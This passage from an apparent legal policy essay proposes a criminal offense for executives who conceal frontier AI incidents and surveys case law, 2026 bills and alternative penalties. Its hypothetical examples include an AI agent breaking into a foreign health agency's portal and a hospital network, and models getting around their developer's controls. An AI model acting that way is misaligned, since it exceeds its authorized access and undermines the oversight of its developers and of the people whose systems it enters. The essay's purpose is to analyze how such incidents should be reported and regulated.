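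Maximum sentences of two years for silence and five for active hiding would be close to those for existing offenses of staying silent about a danger. The government usually has five years to bring federal charges. Robert Toussie did not register for the military draft at 18, and the government indicted him almost eight years later. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this was too late, because Congress had not clearly made the failure to register a continuing offense. An executive who kept a theft secret for more than five years could make the same argument. The statute should therefore define the offense as continuing until the authority learns of the incident.

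The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, bars companies from paying the fines of employees who break it. A concealment offense could copy that rule.

Legal fees are different, since an innocent officer who can't afford a long trial may plead guilty. Banning the company from paying them could also conflict with the constitutional right to a lawyer. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG because the government had pressured the firm to stop paying for their defense. A safer rule would let the company pay and require the officer to repay it after a conviction.

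### A model offense

Put together, these choices give something like the following:

1. A frontier developer must report a listed event to the authority within 72 hours of a senior officer learning of it, and must promptly warn anyone whose systems the event has reached.
2. The listed events are: (a) someone accesses, alters or copies unpublished model weights without permission; (b) a test result meets a danger threshold that the developer or the authority set in writing before the test; (c) a model gets around its developer's controls or enters an outside computer system without permission.
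3. A senior officer commits an offense if he or she knows that a listed event has happened, knows of the duty to report it and, intending to keep it from the authority or a victim, either lets 15 days pass without a report or stops somebody else from reporting.
4. An officer who reports directly, or who honestly believes that the company has reported in full, is not guilty.
5. The maximum sentence is two years, or five if the officer falsified or destroyed records, or paid or threatened anyone to keep quiet. The offense continues until the authority learns of the event.
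6. Prosecutors may not use an officer's own report, or evidence they derive from it, against that officer, except to prove that the report was false.
7. The developer may not pay the officer's fine. It may pay for a defense, which the officer must repay after a conviction.

A chief security officer who changed the passwords after a theft of model weights and told nobody would be guilty after 15 days, if prosecutors could prove the intent. A monthly briefing to the board that listed two trivial incidents and omitted the theft would be good evidence of it. Paying the thief to delete the weights would not be an offense if the officer called the authority the same week, but if the payment was meant to buy the thief's silence and the officer told nobody, the maximum sentence would be five years.

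For a capability finding, the offense could depend on a threshold set in the test plan. The developer that left out its first biological weapons test, in which four of ten volunteers succeeded, did so because two of the four had studied microbiology. If the plan had set the threshold at three successes, that result would be a listed event. An executive who thought the test was spoiled could say so in the report, but would still have to send it, and the jury would not have to decide which test was more scientifically sound. If the plan had set the threshold at five, the executive could leave the result out without committing this offense, and a developer that ran no test would have nothing to report.

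In the example of model misbehavior, the head of testing told nobody outside the company for 84 days after learning that an agent had entered a foreign health agency's portal. Existing silence offenses did not apply to him because nobody's life was at risk. The model offense covers unauthorized entry even without that risk, and he would be guilty after 15 days if he meant to keep the entry from the authority or the health agency. If he had told the chief executive and honestly believed that the company had then reported the intrusion, he would be innocent, and investigators would turn to the chief executive.

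### When the report is a confession

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. It is no obstacle to requiring a report from an officer who has done nothing wrong. But suppose the head of testing had switched off a safeguard to save time, and the agent then broke into a hospital's network. If reckless use of an agent is a crime, a truthful report may amount to a confession, which raises the question of whether the law can punish him for keeping quiet.

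The law can certainly punish the company. The Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it added that an executive who holds company records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors can't tell the jury that he produced them. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a company also can't refuse to answer because the obvious person to write the answer fears incriminating himself. It has to appoint someone who can answer without that risk.

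The individual officer has more protection, and two cases show its limits. Federal law once required professional gamblers to register and pay a special tax. Gambling was illegal in nearly every state, and the tax authorities made lists of those who registered available to prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that claiming the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defense to a charge of not registering.

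*California v. Byers* (1971) concerned a hit-and-run law that required drivers involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give their name and address. Byers, whom the state had also charged with illegal overtaking, argued that stopping would have helped to convict him. He lost by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reasons. Four justices ruled against him because the law applied to all drivers, most of whom had committed no crime, and required only neutral information. Justice Harlan, the fifth vote, thought the risk of self-incrimination was real but that the state's need for the information outweighed it.

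An AI reporting law looks more like the hit-and-run law, because developing AI is legal and the reports are meant to improve safety. But the officer has to describe what happened, which reveals much more than a name and address. The more AI incidents a legislature makes criminal, the closer the officer's position comes to Marchetti's.

Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the government can compel people to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination if it grants them immunity, which bars it from using their testimony or any evidence derived from it against them. California's section 387 protects only the report itself, so it may not protect an officer with a valid claim to the privilege enough.

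After a grant of immunity, prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from somewhere other than the immunized statements, and a case can fail if they can't. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified before Congress under immunity on national television. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

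A legislature could limit the damage by separating the officer's personal report from the company's. Clause 6 covers only the officer's report. The company would still have to submit its own report and preserve its logs, and prosecutors could use both against anyone if they could show that neither came from the officer's protected statements.

### Safe harbors

Clause 6 restricts evidence but leaves the penalties in place. A safe harbor removes or reduces the penalty itself.

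LawAI suggests two versions for the EU. The stronger one, modeled on aviation, would protect a provider from sanctions if it reports an incident. The milder one would need only guidance from the AI Office. The office could say that it will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them instead of penalizing them. The European Commission has already said something similar about companies that follow the Code of Practice.

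The milder version is easy to adopt, but it only states how officials intend to use their discretion. A company whose AI agents have just broken into a bank could not be sure that the promise would hold once the press found out. Under the stronger version, a developer that lost its model weights through terrible security could escape any sanction just by reporting the loss. Some American states saw more toxic pollution after they gave companies sweeping immunity for violations they reported. A safer rule would spare companies that report any penalty for concealment, but reduce the penalty for the incident itself only if they had taken reasonable precautions.

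The conditions should require the company to report before the authority starts asking, correct the report as new facts emerge, and keep the evidence.

The offense would need to treat an officer who has missed the deadline separately, because after 15 days the officer has committed the crime and coming forward means admitting it. In the earlier model, where a conviction cost the executive 200, disclosing an incident in time cost 10, and hiding one with a 40% chance of coming out had an expected cost of 12. If a late report raises the chance of conviction from one in ten to one in two, disclosing then costs 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 110, so a selfish officer would never disclose.

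Suppose the law replaced prosecution with a civil penalty for officers who report late but before anyone asks. With these numbers, they would come forward only if the penalty were less than 2. The law would therefore have to remove almost all of the punishment, but keep some, or officers would have no reason to meet the deadline.

### What the proposals of 2026 would punish

In 2026, American politicians and commentators proposed several kinds of liability for AI companies, nearly all concerning harm. The most prominent proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on October 1. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced the bill, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only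 plans to introduce it.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉, people who operate AI agents would face criminal and civil liability if they know that an agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is low for a crime that could lead to prison. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, and in the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he promises to make developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time".

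None of the provisions 葉 lists punishes concealing an incident. Like any law that punishes harm, the bill could make executives less willing to disclose incidents. Congress could offset this by making concealment an offense and protecting the person who reports.

Others want prosecutors to use existing laws. In *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* (Common Dreams, 2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that AI leaders are endangering other people's lives and property for money, and should face severe consequences if they "mess up". The comparison with drunk driving is useful because a drunk driver who hits someone and leaves the scene commits a separate crime by leaving. The AI proposals mostly address the harm itself rather than its concealment.

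Existing law probably does not cover even the crash. The hacking statute punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to have a highly capable model exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and some internet access. But someone must still have intended the unauthorized access, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system does the intruding. Ohm made a similar point at the Senate hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). LawAI wants prosecutors to test the argument anyway and Congress to extend the statute to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents.

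Slabe's proposed offense of failing to prevent harm would avoid the question of intent. Slabe also considered the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal that the law treat what a company's AI does as the company's own conduct, but objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been. Under Slabe's version, a trial would be about the company's safeguards. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. An executive who hid a theft of weights would not be liable under this offense, because it applies only to companies and only when an AI system has caused harm.

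Tsetis comes closest to proposing a concealment offense. Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. Only the last of these is concealment, and Tsetis doesn't say how a law would define it.

Three other proposals are less relevant here. The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed punishing the development of superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*).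 Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would penalize | Who would be liable | Criminal? | Harm or hiding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Operators and developers | Yes, and civil | Harm |
| LawAI's change to the hacking law | Recklessly causing unauthorized access through agents | Developers and deployers | Yes | Harm |
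| Slabe's offense | Preventable harm above a threshold | Companies | Yes | Harm |
| Tsetis's proposal | Knowingly risky releases, neglect of safety, hiding problems | Individual leaders | Left open | Both |
| GUARD Act | Sexual or dangerous chatbot conduct toward minors | Companies | Yes | Harm |
| Sanders's proposal | Developing superintelligence | AI developers | Yes, up to 20 years | Neither |
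| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties | Developers | No | Harm |

Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act with Representative Jay Obernolte, which Slabe describes as requiring transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. A federal duty to report would make a concealment offense much easier to write. It might also let prosecutors argue, as they successfully did against Sullivan, that an executive willfully caused the company to break its duty, but only if breaking that duty were itself a federal crime.

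### Objections from industry and from critics of new crimes

Most Republicans at the September hearing were reluctant to regulate because they worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst said the United States "must continue to innovate", according to Roll Call. This is a reasonable worry about laws that punish failed experiments, and Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly because it could deter useful work. But it is a weak objection to punishing concealment, because an executive who hides the theft of an American model by Chinese spies is helping China.

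The companies prefer voluntary commitments, such as the September accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Hawley complained at the hearing that AI executives say they want regulation "except that they want to write all the regulations", as LaCasse reports. OpenAI told Roll Call that it would work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It also published a framework for sharing information voluntarily and called for common global standards for incident reporting. LawAI points out that other companies may be less willing, and that competition could change any company's mind. Voluntary promises also become less reliable as incidents become more embarrassing.

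Critics of overcriminalization object that the United States already has more federal crimes than anyone can count, many of them in regulations that ordinary people have never read. The Trump administration shares this concern, and an executive order of May 2025 discourages criminal enforcement of federal regulations, especially where the offense requires no guilty state of mind. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires and choose to disobey, causing or risking substantial public harm. The order does not apply to the enforcement of national security laws.

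The model offense would mostly satisfy that policy, since it requires knowledge of both the event and the duty. The AI Agent Accountability Act fits less well because of its "should have known" standard. The policy also counts against attaching prison terms to incidents that an agency adds to the list by regulation, as LawAI would allow in California. Such additions make sense because new dangers may emerge after the list is written, but with prison terms attached, the agency would be deciding what is a crime. Additions by regulation could carry only civil penalties until the legislature approved them.

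Prosecutors might also never use a new offense, just as they did not use the vehicle safety statute in the Toyota and General Motors cases. A legislature that passed one might believe it had dealt with the problem and neglect more routine measures that would have worked better.

### Alternatives to prosecution

The closest alternative to criminal liability is a civil penalty on the executive. The state would have to show only that the concealment was more likely than not, and could more easily punish carelessness. Regulators would probably use such a penalty more often than prosecutors would seek a prison sentence. But a company or insurer could pay the penalty for the executive, so the ban on indemnity would have to cover civil penalties as well. Ohm would rely more on private lawsuits. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law, with strict liability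 for serious injuries and deaths. Those suits would compensate victims who know what happened to them, but would do little about incidents that stay hidden.

Bans from office are harder to pass on to someone else. American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as officers or directors of public companies, and Sarbanes-Oxley made this easier by lowering the standard from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness". British courts can disqualify directors for up to 15 years. A ban on running safety or security at a frontier developer would badly hurt an ambitious executive and would remove someone who had shown they could not be trusted with an incident, but it would deter a rich founder near retirement much less. The law would also have to stop banned executives from returning as "consultants".

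Clawback, which means taking back pay, is meant to remove the profit from secrecy. If a chief executive hid a theft of model weights for six months and sold $30 million of shares before the news got out, a fine of $250,000 would take less than 1% of the proceeds. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies when a public company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. It lets the SEC recover bonuses and profits from share sales that the chief executive or finance chief received in the year after the company issued those accounts. The Ninth Circuit held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that the officers need not have taken part in the misconduct. An AI version could recover whatever an officer earned from shares between a listed event and its disclosure. It would not require proof of what the officer knew, which is the hardest part of a criminal case, but it would sometimes take money from people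 who had done nothing wrong.

None of these penalties helps when nobody outside the company knows about an incident, but compulsory independent investigation might. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents to find out why they happened, and litigants cannot use its reports as evidence in damages suits. An equivalent for AI could examine logs and question staff without first having to accuse anyone. Without such a body, Alabama used its consumer protection laws to subpoena OpenAI on August 24, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls, according to Slabe. At the Senate hearing, Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, proposed requiring developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties.

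Such investigations are complex and expensive, as Slabe notes, citing METR. An air crash is obvious, but an AI incident may not be, so investigators may need to choose AI developers at random and read their logs without any sign that something went wrong. But the investigations would raise the chance of discovery, which the threat of prosecution depends on, and would show who knew of an incident and when.
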